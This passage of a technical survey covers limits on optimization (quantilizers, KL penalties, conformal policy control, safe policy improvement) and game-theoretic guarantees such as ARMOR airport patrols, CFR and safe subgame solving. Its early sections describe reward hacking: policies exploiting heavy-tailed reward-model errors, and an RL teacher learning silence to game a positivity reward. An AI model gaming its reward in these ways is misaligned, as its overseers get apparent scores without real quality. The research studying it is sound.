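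The trusted policy may be dangerous. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model trained on human text as π₀. Such a model may imitate someone who means well but does harm, and at small q it may even produce the output of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. Small errors in the imitation can also make a disaster much more likely. If the couriers take a disastrous shortcut one time in a million but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it one time in ten.

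An opponent can turn a rare, harmless action into a dangerous one. Suppose the couriers use a certain alley one night in a hundred, so no robber waits there and the records show no losses. If the alley is the fastest route, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses it every night, and a robber soon learns to wait there. The designer had measured a loss of zero, but the theorem still holds. With a robber in the alley, the couriers would lose 1% of their trips at their usual rate of using it, and the theorem's limit for the quantilizer is a hundred times that, or every trip.

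### Penalties on divergence

Developers of language models use a related method. They train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, and subtract a penalty for departing from the base model π₀. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} .$$

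If R is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, training maximizes E[R] − β·KL. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative for each action to zero, with a constant λ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$R(a)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^{*}(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

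If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy multiplies the probability of any action by at most e^{1/β}. With β = 0.217, this limit is 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

A limit on the divergence alone is much weaker, because it restricts an average over actions and not the largest increase in any one action's probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats and keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to at most 1 in 10,000. But a policy that copies π₀ 99% of the time and causes the disaster the other 1% has a divergence of only 0.08 nats.

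*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how a faulty reward can lead training towards such policies. Suppose a response from the base model scores above t with probability 1/t², so the average score is 2. A new policy copies the base model except that, 1 time in 1,000, it picks a response that scores above 10,000. Its average score is about 22, and its divergence from the base model is 0.01 nats. If it instead picks a response that scores above a million 1 time in 100,000, the average is the same and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. If the extreme scores are errors in the reward model, the responses are no better than before.

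This requires heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are not exponentially rare. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. Most of their tests on two open reward models pointed to light tails, and a reward with an upper limit rules the problem out. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

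### Close to an imitator, far from the person

A base model only imitates the people whose text it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can stay close to the imitator while doing things those people would almost never do. If a person never takes some action but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person.

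Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the person, with more weight on simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the person will behave as usual until some new event, such as the first snowfall in the data, and from then on do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Before the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so no data can count against it. If it takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator still gives it about a millionth of the ordinary hypothesis's weight. After the event, an agent can act as it predicts while diverging from the imitator by a total of only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however many steps remain. More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

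No real system is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher who earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which kept the student silent too. It used most of the budget on the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time.

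A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make certain a pattern that originally had a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think, though they did not measure it, that fewer than 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student in this way, which would put the agent further from people than from the model. The experiment does show that a limit per word can mislead, since longer conversations had a lower divergence per word but no smaller share of silences.

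One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. For example, if one model gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, and another gives left 0.4 and right 0.6, the imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator for language models.

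Some later work applies the same caution to the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overestimates, and policies trained on it did better without a divergence penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual responses before picking the best of N. Both depend on recognizing which responses have wrong scores, and neither makes the base model imitate people better.

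### Setting the limit from data

A designer still has to choose q or β. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose a similar limit using records of what the trusted policy did and whether each action caused harm. The method caps the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the trusted policy's, then rescales the capped probabilities to sum to one. While a quantilizer's bound assumes that every harmful action may become more likely, this method estimates the new policy's risk by weighting each recorded harm by how much more or less often the new policy would take that action. It raises the cap step by step and stops before the estimated risk exceeds a target α.

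To allow for harms missing from the records, the program adds one imaginary observation with the largest possible loss B and the largest weight. The theorem then states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes when one observation is replaced. The trusted policy can be the very program that produced the records, with known probabilities, so the method doesn't need an imitation of a person.

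Because of the imaginary observation, certifying a very small risk takes many records. If the largest weight is 100, the average weight is 1 and B = 1, a target of 1 in 10,000 takes about a million harmless records. The experiments used far looser targets. When a small language model designed sequences for a simulated biology task without the cap, over 80% of its designs were soon invalid. With the cap, the method controlled this share, and targets above 60% led to slightly better designs than using no cap. The guarantee also applies only to the average over situations, so the risk in one kind of situation can be far above α.

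### Departing from a baseline only where data suffice

Safe policy improvement compares the new policy's reward, not its harm, with that of a trusted baseline. Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, define the goal as a new policy π whose expected return V^π(s₀) satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\,V^{\pi}(s_0)\ge V^{\pi_0}(s_0)-\zeta\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta ,$$

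where ζ is a small permitted loss and the probability covers the data recorded under the baseline π₀. A standard algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state of the data. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must give the action exactly the baseline's probability. It puts the rest of the probability on the best of the well-tested actions. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains that a binary search can find a threshold for any chosen ζ and δ.

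SPIBB computes a policy for every state, which becomes too slow in large problems. Castellini and colleagues developed MCTS-SPIBB, which applies the same rule inside Monte-Carlo tree search. At each node, if the baseline gives the poorly tested actions a total probability of 0.3, the search picks one of them 30% of the time, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. The other 70% of the time, UCT picks among the well-tested actions.

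They prove that the estimated value converges to that of SPIBB's policy as the number of simulations m grows. The average error is of order ln(m)/m, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth. The proof relies on Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis, which has the gap described earlier. With few simulations, the search may also choose the wrong action among the well-tested ones and do worse than the baseline.

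In tests on a small grid and a network of seven computers, neither SPIBB nor MCTS-SPIBB fell below the baseline, even in the worst 15% of runs. An algorithm that treated all the data as reliable did fall below the baseline when given only two to five recorded runs. SPIBB could handle at most 12 computers. MCTS-SPIBB still improved on the baseline with 35 computers (about 34 billion states), taking about 12 seconds per decision, but the improvement was smaller because only 4% of the actions were well tested. The method still needs a list of states that recur often enough to count, and *Deep SPI* (2025) argues that this makes classic safe policy improvement unsuitable for inputs such as images.

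"Safe" in this literature means "probably not much worse than the baseline". Suppose the baseline is the detour from the earlier example, which earns 0.90 and never ends in a fall. Switching to the bridge, which earns 0.95 on average and ends in a fall 5% of the time, counts as a safe policy improvement even with ζ = 0.

The rule can also preserve a dangerous action. Suppose the baseline is the flawless robot beside the drop that still explores with ε = 0.01, and the data contain 10,000 visits to each edge cell. The robot has stepped south about 25 times from each. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB must keep the probability of going south at 0.0025, so the new robot still falls on about 22% of its trips. The algorithm may not remove the action until about 50 robots have fallen from each cell. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe policy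 improvement with a shield, which can block the step south regardless of what the baseline did.

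## Random strategies against an opponent

An opponent can adapt to the policy, as a robber does when he learns which alley the couriers use and waits there. A guarantee against him must therefore hold whatever he does. Game theory provides such a guarantee for zero-sum games, in which one player gains whatever the other loses.

### One guard and two terminals

Suppose one guard protects an airport with two terminals. A successful attack costs 5 at the first terminal and 3 at the second, and an attack on a guarded terminal costs nothing. If the guard always stands at the first terminal, an attacker who has watched for a few days attacks the second, and the loss is 3. That is the best fixed choice. If the guard instead goes to the first terminal with probability q each day, the expected loss is

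$$5(1-q)\ \text{ if the attacker picks the first},\qquad 3q\ \text{ if he picks the second}.$$

The larger of the two expected losses is smallest when they are equal, at q = 5/8. The expected loss is then 1.875 whichever terminal the attacker targets, so knowing q doesn't help him.

The attacker can randomize too. If he picks the first terminal with probability 3/8, he can expect to cause a loss of 1.875 wherever the guard stands, so no patrol strategy can guarantee less. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two limits meet in this way in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. If L(i, j) is the loss when the defender plays i and the opponent plays j, his minimax theorem states that

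$$\min_{x}\max_{j}\sum_i x_i L(i,j)\;=\;\max_{y}\min_{i}\sum_j y_j L(i,j)\;=\;v,$$

where x and y are mixed strategies and v is the value of the game. A defender who plays the best x has an expected loss of at most v against every opponent, including one who knows x but not the outcome of today's draw. The defender doesn't have to estimate how likely each attack is. (A program may find x only approximately, and the next section covers how much an opponent can gain from the errors.)

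The theorem limits only the average loss. The first terminal is open on 3/8 of days and the second on 5/8, so an attack on the second succeeds 62.5% of the time. Tossing a fair coin would lower the highest chance of success to 50% but raise the expected loss to 2.5. Limiting the probability of harm can therefore require a different strategy from limiting the expected loss. An attacker who can try the first terminal on ten different days has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

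### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a larger version of this calculation since August 2007. Their program, ARMOR, schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its eight terminals (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*). *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, explains that ARMOR builds a separate game for each time slot, using experts' formulas for how much an attack on each target would matter. It computes the best mixed strategy against an attacker who has learned that strategy by watching, then draws a schedule from it. Before ARMOR, the police repeated a fixed sequence of checkpoints, so an observer could work out where the next one would be.

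*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collects the early evidence. In the model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protect the terminals better than six scheduled uniformly at random, but this comparison assumes that the model is correct. In laboratory games, volunteers earned money by robbing pirates of their gold. ARMOR's schedules did better against the volunteers than uniform ones in every condition, whether or not the volunteers could observe the defense.

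Evidence from the airport itself is weaker, partly because nobody can count the attacks that the patrols deterred. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but "not conclusive". According to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues in *Security Applications*, the police also reported more arrests after they began using ARMOR. But a larger budget had meanwhile let them run several checkpoints a day instead of one, which could explain the increase.

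Fare evasion is common enough to measure. In MIRI's *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, Tambe, whose group developed ARMOR, describes a 21-day test on Los Angeles trains. Patrols planned by a game-theoretic scheduler caught significantly more fare evaders than patrols planned by a uniform random scheduler supplemented by human intelligence. This is good evidence that the method beats simpler ways of randomizing, but it doesn't test the minimax guarantee. That guarantee concerns the most damaging opponent, and most fare evaders probably don't study patrol statistics. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* reports that the airport and port programs were still in use in 2016.

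### Two snowball games

The patrol game ends after one move by each side. In a concurrent stochastic game, the players move simultaneously in every round, and their moves, possibly together with chance, determine the next state. In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) ask how certain a player can be of reaching a target state against every opponent. They distinguish three degrees of certainty and use two snowball games to show that the three differ.

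In the game left-or-right, a player throws a snowball at one of two windows in each round, while the opponent stands behind one of them. An opponent who knows the thrower's deterministic plan can always stand behind the other window. If the thrower chooses the window by tossing a fair coin, each throw hits with probability ½ whatever the opponent does. The first hit takes two rounds on average, and the thrower eventually hits with probability one. The win is almost-sure rather than sure because every throw could miss, just as a coin could land tails forever.

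In hide-or-run, a player hides behind a small hill and wants to get home without being hit. The opponent has a single snowball.

| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player hides | Another round | The snowball is gone and the player gets home |
| Player runs | The player gets home | The player is hit |

Suppose the player runs with probability p in each round. The opponent can hit only by throwing in a round when the player happens to run, and there is only one throw, so the risk is at most p. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, calculate the probability W of getting home against an opponent who throws with probability x in each round:

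$$W=p(1-x)+(1-p)x+(1-p)(1-x)W\quad\Longrightarrow\quad W=1-\frac{xp}{p+x(1-p)}\ \ge\ 1-p .$$

With p = 1%, the player gets home with probability at least 99%. But if the opponent waits, getting home takes 100 rounds on average, and with p = 0.01% it takes 10,000.

No strategy wins with probability one. If the player never runs, the opponent can wait forever. If the player runs with positive probability in some round, an opponent who knows the strategy can throw in that round. The win is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure.

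| Degree | Guarantee against every opponent | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | Every possible run reaches the target | At most the number of states |
| Almost-sure | The probability is one | No fixed limit, but the average is limited |
| Limit-sure only | The probability can be as close to one as desired | No limit, even on the average |

The difference between almost-sure and limit-sure arises because the players move at the same time. It disappears in MDPs and turn-based games. In hide-or-run, the player could avoid the snowball with certainty by hiding forever, so p is the risk the player accepts to get home at all.

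De Alfaro and colleagues give fast algorithms that find the states from which each degree of certainty is achievable. Like an absolute shield, these algorithms need to know only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. (The section on model checking covers software that computes actual probabilities for such games.)

### Seven terraces

A limit-sure win can be useless in practice. *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* (Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, 2009) describes a game in which Dante has to climb seven terraces of Purgatory to reach Paradise. Each day, Lucifer hides a penny heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which.

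- If Dante guesses correctly, he moves up one terrace.
- If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace.
- If he wrongly guesses tails, he loses forever.

Dante can make his chance of reaching Paradise as close to 1 as he likes, but playing for even a ¾ chance can take him about 10²⁵ years.

A version with two terraces shows why. Dante can win with probability ¾ by guessing tails with probability 1/16 on the first terrace and 1/5 on the second. Suppose Lucifer always hides heads on the first terrace and tails on the second. Each time Dante starts from the bottom, he is lost with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. Otherwise he reaches the second terrace, where he guesses correctly one time in five and otherwise returns to the bottom. Each attempt therefore ends in Paradise 18.75% of the time and starts again 75% of the time. Dante wins three times as often as he loses, so he wins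 with probability ¾.

Lucifer can keep sending Dante back to the first terrace, so Dante faces the risk there many times. That risk has to be small compared with his chance of finishing the climb. But if he almost never guesses tails on the first terrace, Lucifer can hide tails and keep him there for a long time. Adding terraces makes a successful climb rarer, so the risk on the first terrace has to be smaller too.

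Hansen and colleagues prove that any strategy that wins with probability 1 − ε on n terraces, where ε is less than ½, must at some point use a positive probability no larger than

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon^{2}}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2^{\,n-2}} .$$

For ε = ¼ the fraction in brackets is 1/12, and each additional terrace squares the limit.

| Terraces | Some probability must be no larger than |
|---|---|
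| 2 | 1 in 12 |
| 3 | 1 in 144 |
| 4 | 1 in 20,736 |
| 5 | 1 in 430 million |
| 6 | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 7 | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁴ |

For seven terraces, the paper prints 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴, but the formula gives 2.9 × 10⁻³⁵. Such probabilities are called doubly exponentially small, because the number of terraces appears in an exponent of an exponent. Lucifer can make Dante's expected stay at least 2 × 10²⁵ years, even if Dante adapts to Lucifer's earlier moves. At a billion moves per second, the game would still last about 200 billion years. Hansen and colleagues suggest that Dante might do better in practice by tossing a fair coin every day, which gets him out within a week with probability 1/128.

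The patience of a strategy is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. A fair coin has a patience of 2, and the strategy of running with probability p ≤ ½ in hide-or-run has a patience of 1/p. High patience is a problem for software as well as for Dante. Many programs decide whether a random event happens by comparing its probability with a random number with 53 binary digits, so they can't produce an event rarer than about 1 in 10¹⁶. On the seven terraces, such a program would risk a fatal guess more than 10¹⁸ times as often as it should.

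### Staying safe can take as much patience

Unlike Dante, who has to reach a goal, a player who only has to avoid a bad state always has an optimal strategy in a finite game. Kiefer and colleagues give a short proof. Let v(s) be the highest probability of staying safe that the player can guarantee from state s. In every state s, some mixture of actions keeps the expected value of v at the next state at v(s) or higher, whatever the opponent does. If the player always uses these mixtures, the expected value of v never falls below its starting value v(s₀). Since v is zero in the bad state and at most one elsewhere, the player stays safe with probability at least v(s₀). The same approach fails for a player who has to reach a goal. In hide-or-run, for example, always hiding keeps the value at one but never brings the player home.

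If complete safety is achievable, the player doesn't need to randomize, because every action in the optimal mixture must be free of risk and the player can always choose the same one. When some risk is unavoidable, the optimal mixture can require enormous patience. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015) prove this in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, using a game called the Purgatory Duel. Before each attempt at the climb, a fair coin decides which player climbs and which hides the penny. If the attempts go on forever, the player who has to stay safe wins. That player must sometimes climb, and so needs doubly exponentially small probabilities, as Dante does.

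Researchers constructed these games as worst cases for their proofs, so the games don't show how often real problems need such small probabilities. The patrol strategy, for example, uses no probability smaller than 3/8. But an engineer can't assume that a good strategy for a small game uses probabilities large enough for a computer to draw or a test to detect.

### Keeping the draw secret

The minimax guarantee assumes that the opponent may know the strategy but not the draw. If the attacker learns each morning where the guard is, he attacks the other terminal. The expected loss is then 5/8 × 3 + 3/8 × 5 = 3.75, which is worse than the loss of 3 with a guard who never moves. The random patrol is still better than the fixed guard if the attacker learns the position on fewer than 60% of days.

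ARMOR runs on computers with no network connection, but someone driving to the airport can still see a checkpoint. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows how much a single observation can reveal. In its example, two guards protect four targets. Without a leak, the defender's best strategy is to guard targets 1 and 2 with probability ⅔ each and targets 3 and 4 with probability ⅓ each, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0. The example then lets the attacker see whether target 1 has a guard.

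| How the defender places the two guards | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together (⅔) or 3 and 4 together (⅓) | −4/3 |
| All six pairs, with the same probability for each target as before | −8/9 |
| Always target 1, with the other guard at 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −1/3 |

In the first row, an opponent who looks at target 1 learns where both guards are. In the last row, the opponent learns nothing, because target 1 always has a guard. The example suggests randomizing only where the opponent can't see, but finding the best placement is NP-hard in general.

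The draw also has to be unpredictable. People are bad at inventing random sequences, and a computer program may start from too small a seed. The 5/8 patrol needs about 0.95 bits of randomness per day. If a program computes every day's position from a 32-bit seed, only about 4 billion sequences are possible. An attacker who has the program and watches for seven weeks will usually find that only one seed matches the patrols he has seen, and can then predict every later one.

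*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) proves that in any zero-sum game where equilibrium play in a single round needs randomness, the players need a number of random bits proportional to the number of rounds. Otherwise an opponent with unlimited computing power can do better than the value of the game. A cryptographic generator can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can tell from a random one, but only if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, though nobody has proved it. With such a generator, the guarantee holds only against opponents with limited computing power.

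If an opponent learns something about a defender's randomness, the resulting increase in the defender's average loss can be calculated. Let X be the source of the defender's randomness and Y a related signal that the opponent observes. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, prove that the average payoff a player can secure over many rounds depends on the source only through its conditional entropy H(X | Y), the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. In the patrol game, if that uncertainty is half what the 5/8 strategy needs, the best achievable average loss is about 2.44, halfway between 1.875 and 3. The guard can achieve this by randomizing fully on half the days and staying at the first terminal on the others. The guard couldn't improve on this result by knowing exactly what the opponent has observed.

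### Payoffs, missing moves and bad days

The value of the game is only as accurate as the losses used to calculate it. Suppose an attack on the second terminal really causes a loss of 6 instead of 3. The guard still goes to the first terminal 5/8 of the time, so the expected loss from an attack on the second is 3.75, twice the calculated limit. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. ARMOR's strategies barely changed when they quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, but multiplying all the losses by the same factor is a milder test than getting one target's loss wrong.

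ARMOR also depends on what the attacker wants, because its games need not be zero-sum. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, illustrates the danger with an example that has two targets. The attacker gains 1 by attacking an unguarded target and loses 1 by attacking a guarded one.

| Police payoff if the attacker picks | Guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| First target | 10 | 0 |
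| Second target | 0 | −10 |

With one guard, the method behind ARMOR would guard the first target just under half the time. The attacker then slightly prefers the first target, and the police can expect a payoff of almost 5. But if the attacker prefers the second target for reasons of his own, their expected payoff is almost −5. If they always guarded the second target, they would get 0 against any attacker. The minimax theorem supports only guarantees like this, which don't depend on the attacker's motives.

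The guarantee against every opponent covers only opponents who use the moves in the model. If the model leaves out a cargo gate worth 4, an attacker who finds it causes a loss of 4 whatever the guard does. Two attackers who strike both terminals at once always find one unguarded, and the expected loss is again 3.75. ARMOR's model has one attacker who picks one target, so its calculations don't cover a coordinated attack.

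Even if the model is complete and the draw stays secret, a random strategy can lead to a larger loss than a fixed one. An attack on the first terminal causes a loss of 5 with probability 3/8, whereas a guard who always stands there limits the loss from any single attack to 3. If the airport could recover from a loss of 3 but not 5, the fixed guard would be the safer choice, although its expected loss is 60% higher.

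## Measuring how badly a strategy can be beaten

The minimax theorem promises the value of a game only to a player who uses exactly the right mixed strategy. A program usually finds an approximation, and an opponent may profit from the errors. The exploitability of a strategy x is the most that an opponent can gain in this way:

$$\mathrm{expl}(x)=v-\min_{y}u(x,y),$$

where v is the value of the game and u(x, y) is the player's expected payoff against an opponent who uses strategy y. An opponent's strategy that reaches the minimum is called a best response. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero only if x guarantees the full value.

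Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30%, and scissors 30%. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so the value of the game is 0.

| Opponent always plays | Program wins | Program loses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |

An opponent who mixes these actions gets an average of the three results, which can't be better than the best of them. The program's exploitability is therefore 0.1 per round. The program breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, so a test against that opponent would not reveal the weakness.

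In the patrol game, small errors do little damage. If the guard goes to the first terminal 60% of the time instead of 62.5%, the worst attack causes an expected loss of 5 × 0.4 = 2 instead of 1.875, so the exploitability is 0.125.

In a longer game, an opponent playing against a fixed strategy faces a Markov decision process (MDP), or a partially observable one (POMDP) if the game hides information. Computing the strategy's exploitability means finding the opponent's best policy in that process. This is feasible for small games, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) notes that an exact calculation is infeasible for Go because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible states.

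### From low regret to a near-equilibrium

Programs can find strategies with low exploitability by playing against themselves. In the theory behind this method, regret is how much more a program would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best, which is a simpler standard than the earlier one. If a program earned 0.2 per round and the best single action, paper, would have earned 0.25 against the same moves, its average regret is 0.05.

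Let two programs play a zero-sum game many times, with average regrets r₁ and r₂, and let ū be the first program's average payoff.

1. The first program's best fixed action would have earned ū + r₁. This is the most that anyone can earn against the second program's average strategy, so it is at least v. Hence ū ≥ v − r₁.
2. The second program's best fixed action would have held the first program's average strategy x̄ to ū − r₂. No other opponent can hold it to less.
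3. So x̄ guarantees at least v − r₁ − r₂, and

$$\mathrm{expl}(\bar x)\le r_1+r_2 .$$

If both average regrets are 0.01, the exploitability is at most 0.02. The bound covers the average strategy over all rounds, but the strategy in the last round may be much worse. Two programs can cycle through rock, paper and scissors so that a well-chosen opponent would win every round, even though their average strategies play each move about a third of the time.

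Regret matching is one rule that drives regret to zero. It picks each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. For example, if a program's total regret is 3 for rock, 1 for paper and less than zero for scissors, it next plays rock with probability ¾ and paper with probability ¼.

Poker needs an extra step, because a player can't see the opponent's cards. In a tiny version, both players put one chip in the pot. The first gets a king or a jack with equal probability, and the second always has a queen. The first player may bet another chip, and the second must then call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). Without a bet, the higher card wins the pot. Suppose the first player bets with every king and with a fraction b of jacks. For the second player, the two replies to a bet are worth

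$$\text{call: }\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac b2(+2)=b-1,\qquad \text{fold: }-\tfrac12-\tfrac b2 .$$

The weights ½ and b/2 are the probabilities that chance and the opponent lead to each situation the second player might be in. They leave out the player's own probability of getting there, so game theorists call the values computed with them counterfactual values. At b = ⅓, calling and folding are both worth −⅔. At b = ½, calling is worth −0.5 and folding −0.75, so the regret for not calling grows and the player calls more often.

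Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) applies a rule such as regret matching to these values at every decision point. A player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at these points, so if those all shrink, the average strategies approach an equilibrium by the argument above. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2017) credits the method to Zinkevich and colleagues. Variants of it led to programs that beat professional poker players. In the tiny game, the first player ends up betting with a third of jacks, the second calls two thirds of bets, and the first wins an average of ⅓ of a chip per hand.

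### Two drivers at a crossing

The argument holds only if one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing every day. A driver who goes while the other waits earns 1, a driver who waits earns 0, and if both go, each loses 10. They take turns, so each earns ½ on average. Always waiting would have earned a driver 0, and always going would have earned −4.5, so neither has any regret.

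Each driver's average strategy is to go half the time. If they toss separate coins to decide, they crash on a quarter of days, and each has an expected payoff of ¼ − 10/4 = −2.25. Either could do better by waiting. In games like this, low regret leads only to what Kovařík and Lisý call coarse correlated equilibria, which describe the joint pattern of play. Averaging each driver's strategy separately loses the turn-taking in that pattern.

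Games with more than two players have the same problem, even when payoffs sum to zero. If we add a third person who makes no choices and receives whatever the drivers lose, the crossing becomes a three-player zero-sum game. CFR can still produce strong programs for such games, but its low regret no longer limits how badly the other players can beat them. An exact equilibrium doesn't help much either. In one equilibrium, one driver always goes and the other always waits, but if both drivers follow the "always go" strategy, they crash every day.

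### Re-solving part of a poker game

A full poker game is too large to solve in detail, so a program can compute a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand, then compute a more detailed one for the current situation during play. This local search can make a good poker strategy much worse, although it is sound in principle in chess or Go, where the value of a position doesn't depend on how the players reached it.

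In the tiny game, the program holds the queen, and its equilibrium strategy is to call ⅔ of bets. Suppose it faces a bet and re-solves only that decision, assuming the opponent bets with every king and a third of jacks. The opponent then holds a king 75% of the time, so calling and folding both lose one chip on average. Every strategy looks optimal, and the solver may return "always fold". An opponent who learns this can bet with every jack too and win one chip on every hand, so the program's exploitability has risen from 0 to ⅔.

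The mistake was to treat the opponent's betting habits as fixed. Safe subgame solving instead limits what the opponent can earn with each possible hand. If the program calls with probability c, a bet with a king earns the opponent 1 + c and a bet with a jack earns 1 − 3c. Under the original strategy these are 5/3 and −1. The new strategy must not raise either:

$$1+c\le\tfrac53\quad\text{and}\quad 1-3c\le-1,$$

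which leaves only c = ⅔. In a larger subgame many strategies pass the test, and the solver looks for one that reduces the opponent's earnings. Since no hand gains by entering the subgame, the whole strategy is no more exploitable than before.

Brown and Sandholm improved this method in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). Their version loosens the limits where the opponent must already have given up expected winnings to reach the subgame. It can also repeat the calculation as the hand goes on, including after bet sizes that the rough strategy left out. Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The guarantee is relative to the rough strategy, so the refined strategy may also be easy to beat if the rough one is. The guarantee also requires accurate values for the opponent's hands.

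### Tree search when both players move at once

UCT converges in games where players take turns, but it can fail to find a good strategy when players move simultaneously, because its selection rule is deterministic apart from ties.

Suppose player 1 can either take a guaranteed 0.7 or play matching pennies. In matching pennies, both players pick heads or tails, and player 1 gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Player 2 always gets 1 minus player 1's payoff. Matching pennies is worth 0.5 to player 1, who should therefore take the 0.7. In UCT's simulations, both players try heads first and then tails, so they match both times. Both of player 1's actions now average 1, and both of player 2's average 0. From then on, each player picks the action it has tried less often, or heads if there is a tie, so they match in every simulation. The search therefore estimates that the game is worth 1,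 and player 1 gives up 0.7 for a game that guarantees only 0.5.

Breaking ties at random would end this particular lockstep, but Kovařík and Lisý report an earlier result that UCT's selection rule fails to converge to an equilibrium even in a simple one-stage game.

They study rules that randomize and are Hannan consistent, which means that average regret tends to zero whatever the opponent does. Regret matching is one, if it also explores. Another is Exp3, which gives actions with higher estimated total rewards exponentially more probability and mixes in some uniform exploration. (With a fixed exploration rate, some regret remains.) Surprisingly, Hannan consistency at every node is still not enough. In their counterexample, player 1 chooses between X, which earns 0, and Y, which leads to matching pennies. The best policy is always Y, for an average of ½. Suppose that the players fall into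 this pattern:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses | Y | X | X | Y |
| Reward received | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What Y would have earned | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward in the pennies game alternates between 1 and 0, but it changes only when the search visits that game. After round 1 the next reward is 0, and it stays 0 until player 1 chooses Y again in round 4. Always choosing Y therefore seems to earn ¼, the same as player 1 gets, so there is no regret to correct. Kovařík and Lisý construct Hannan-consistent rules that settle into this pattern when used against each other.

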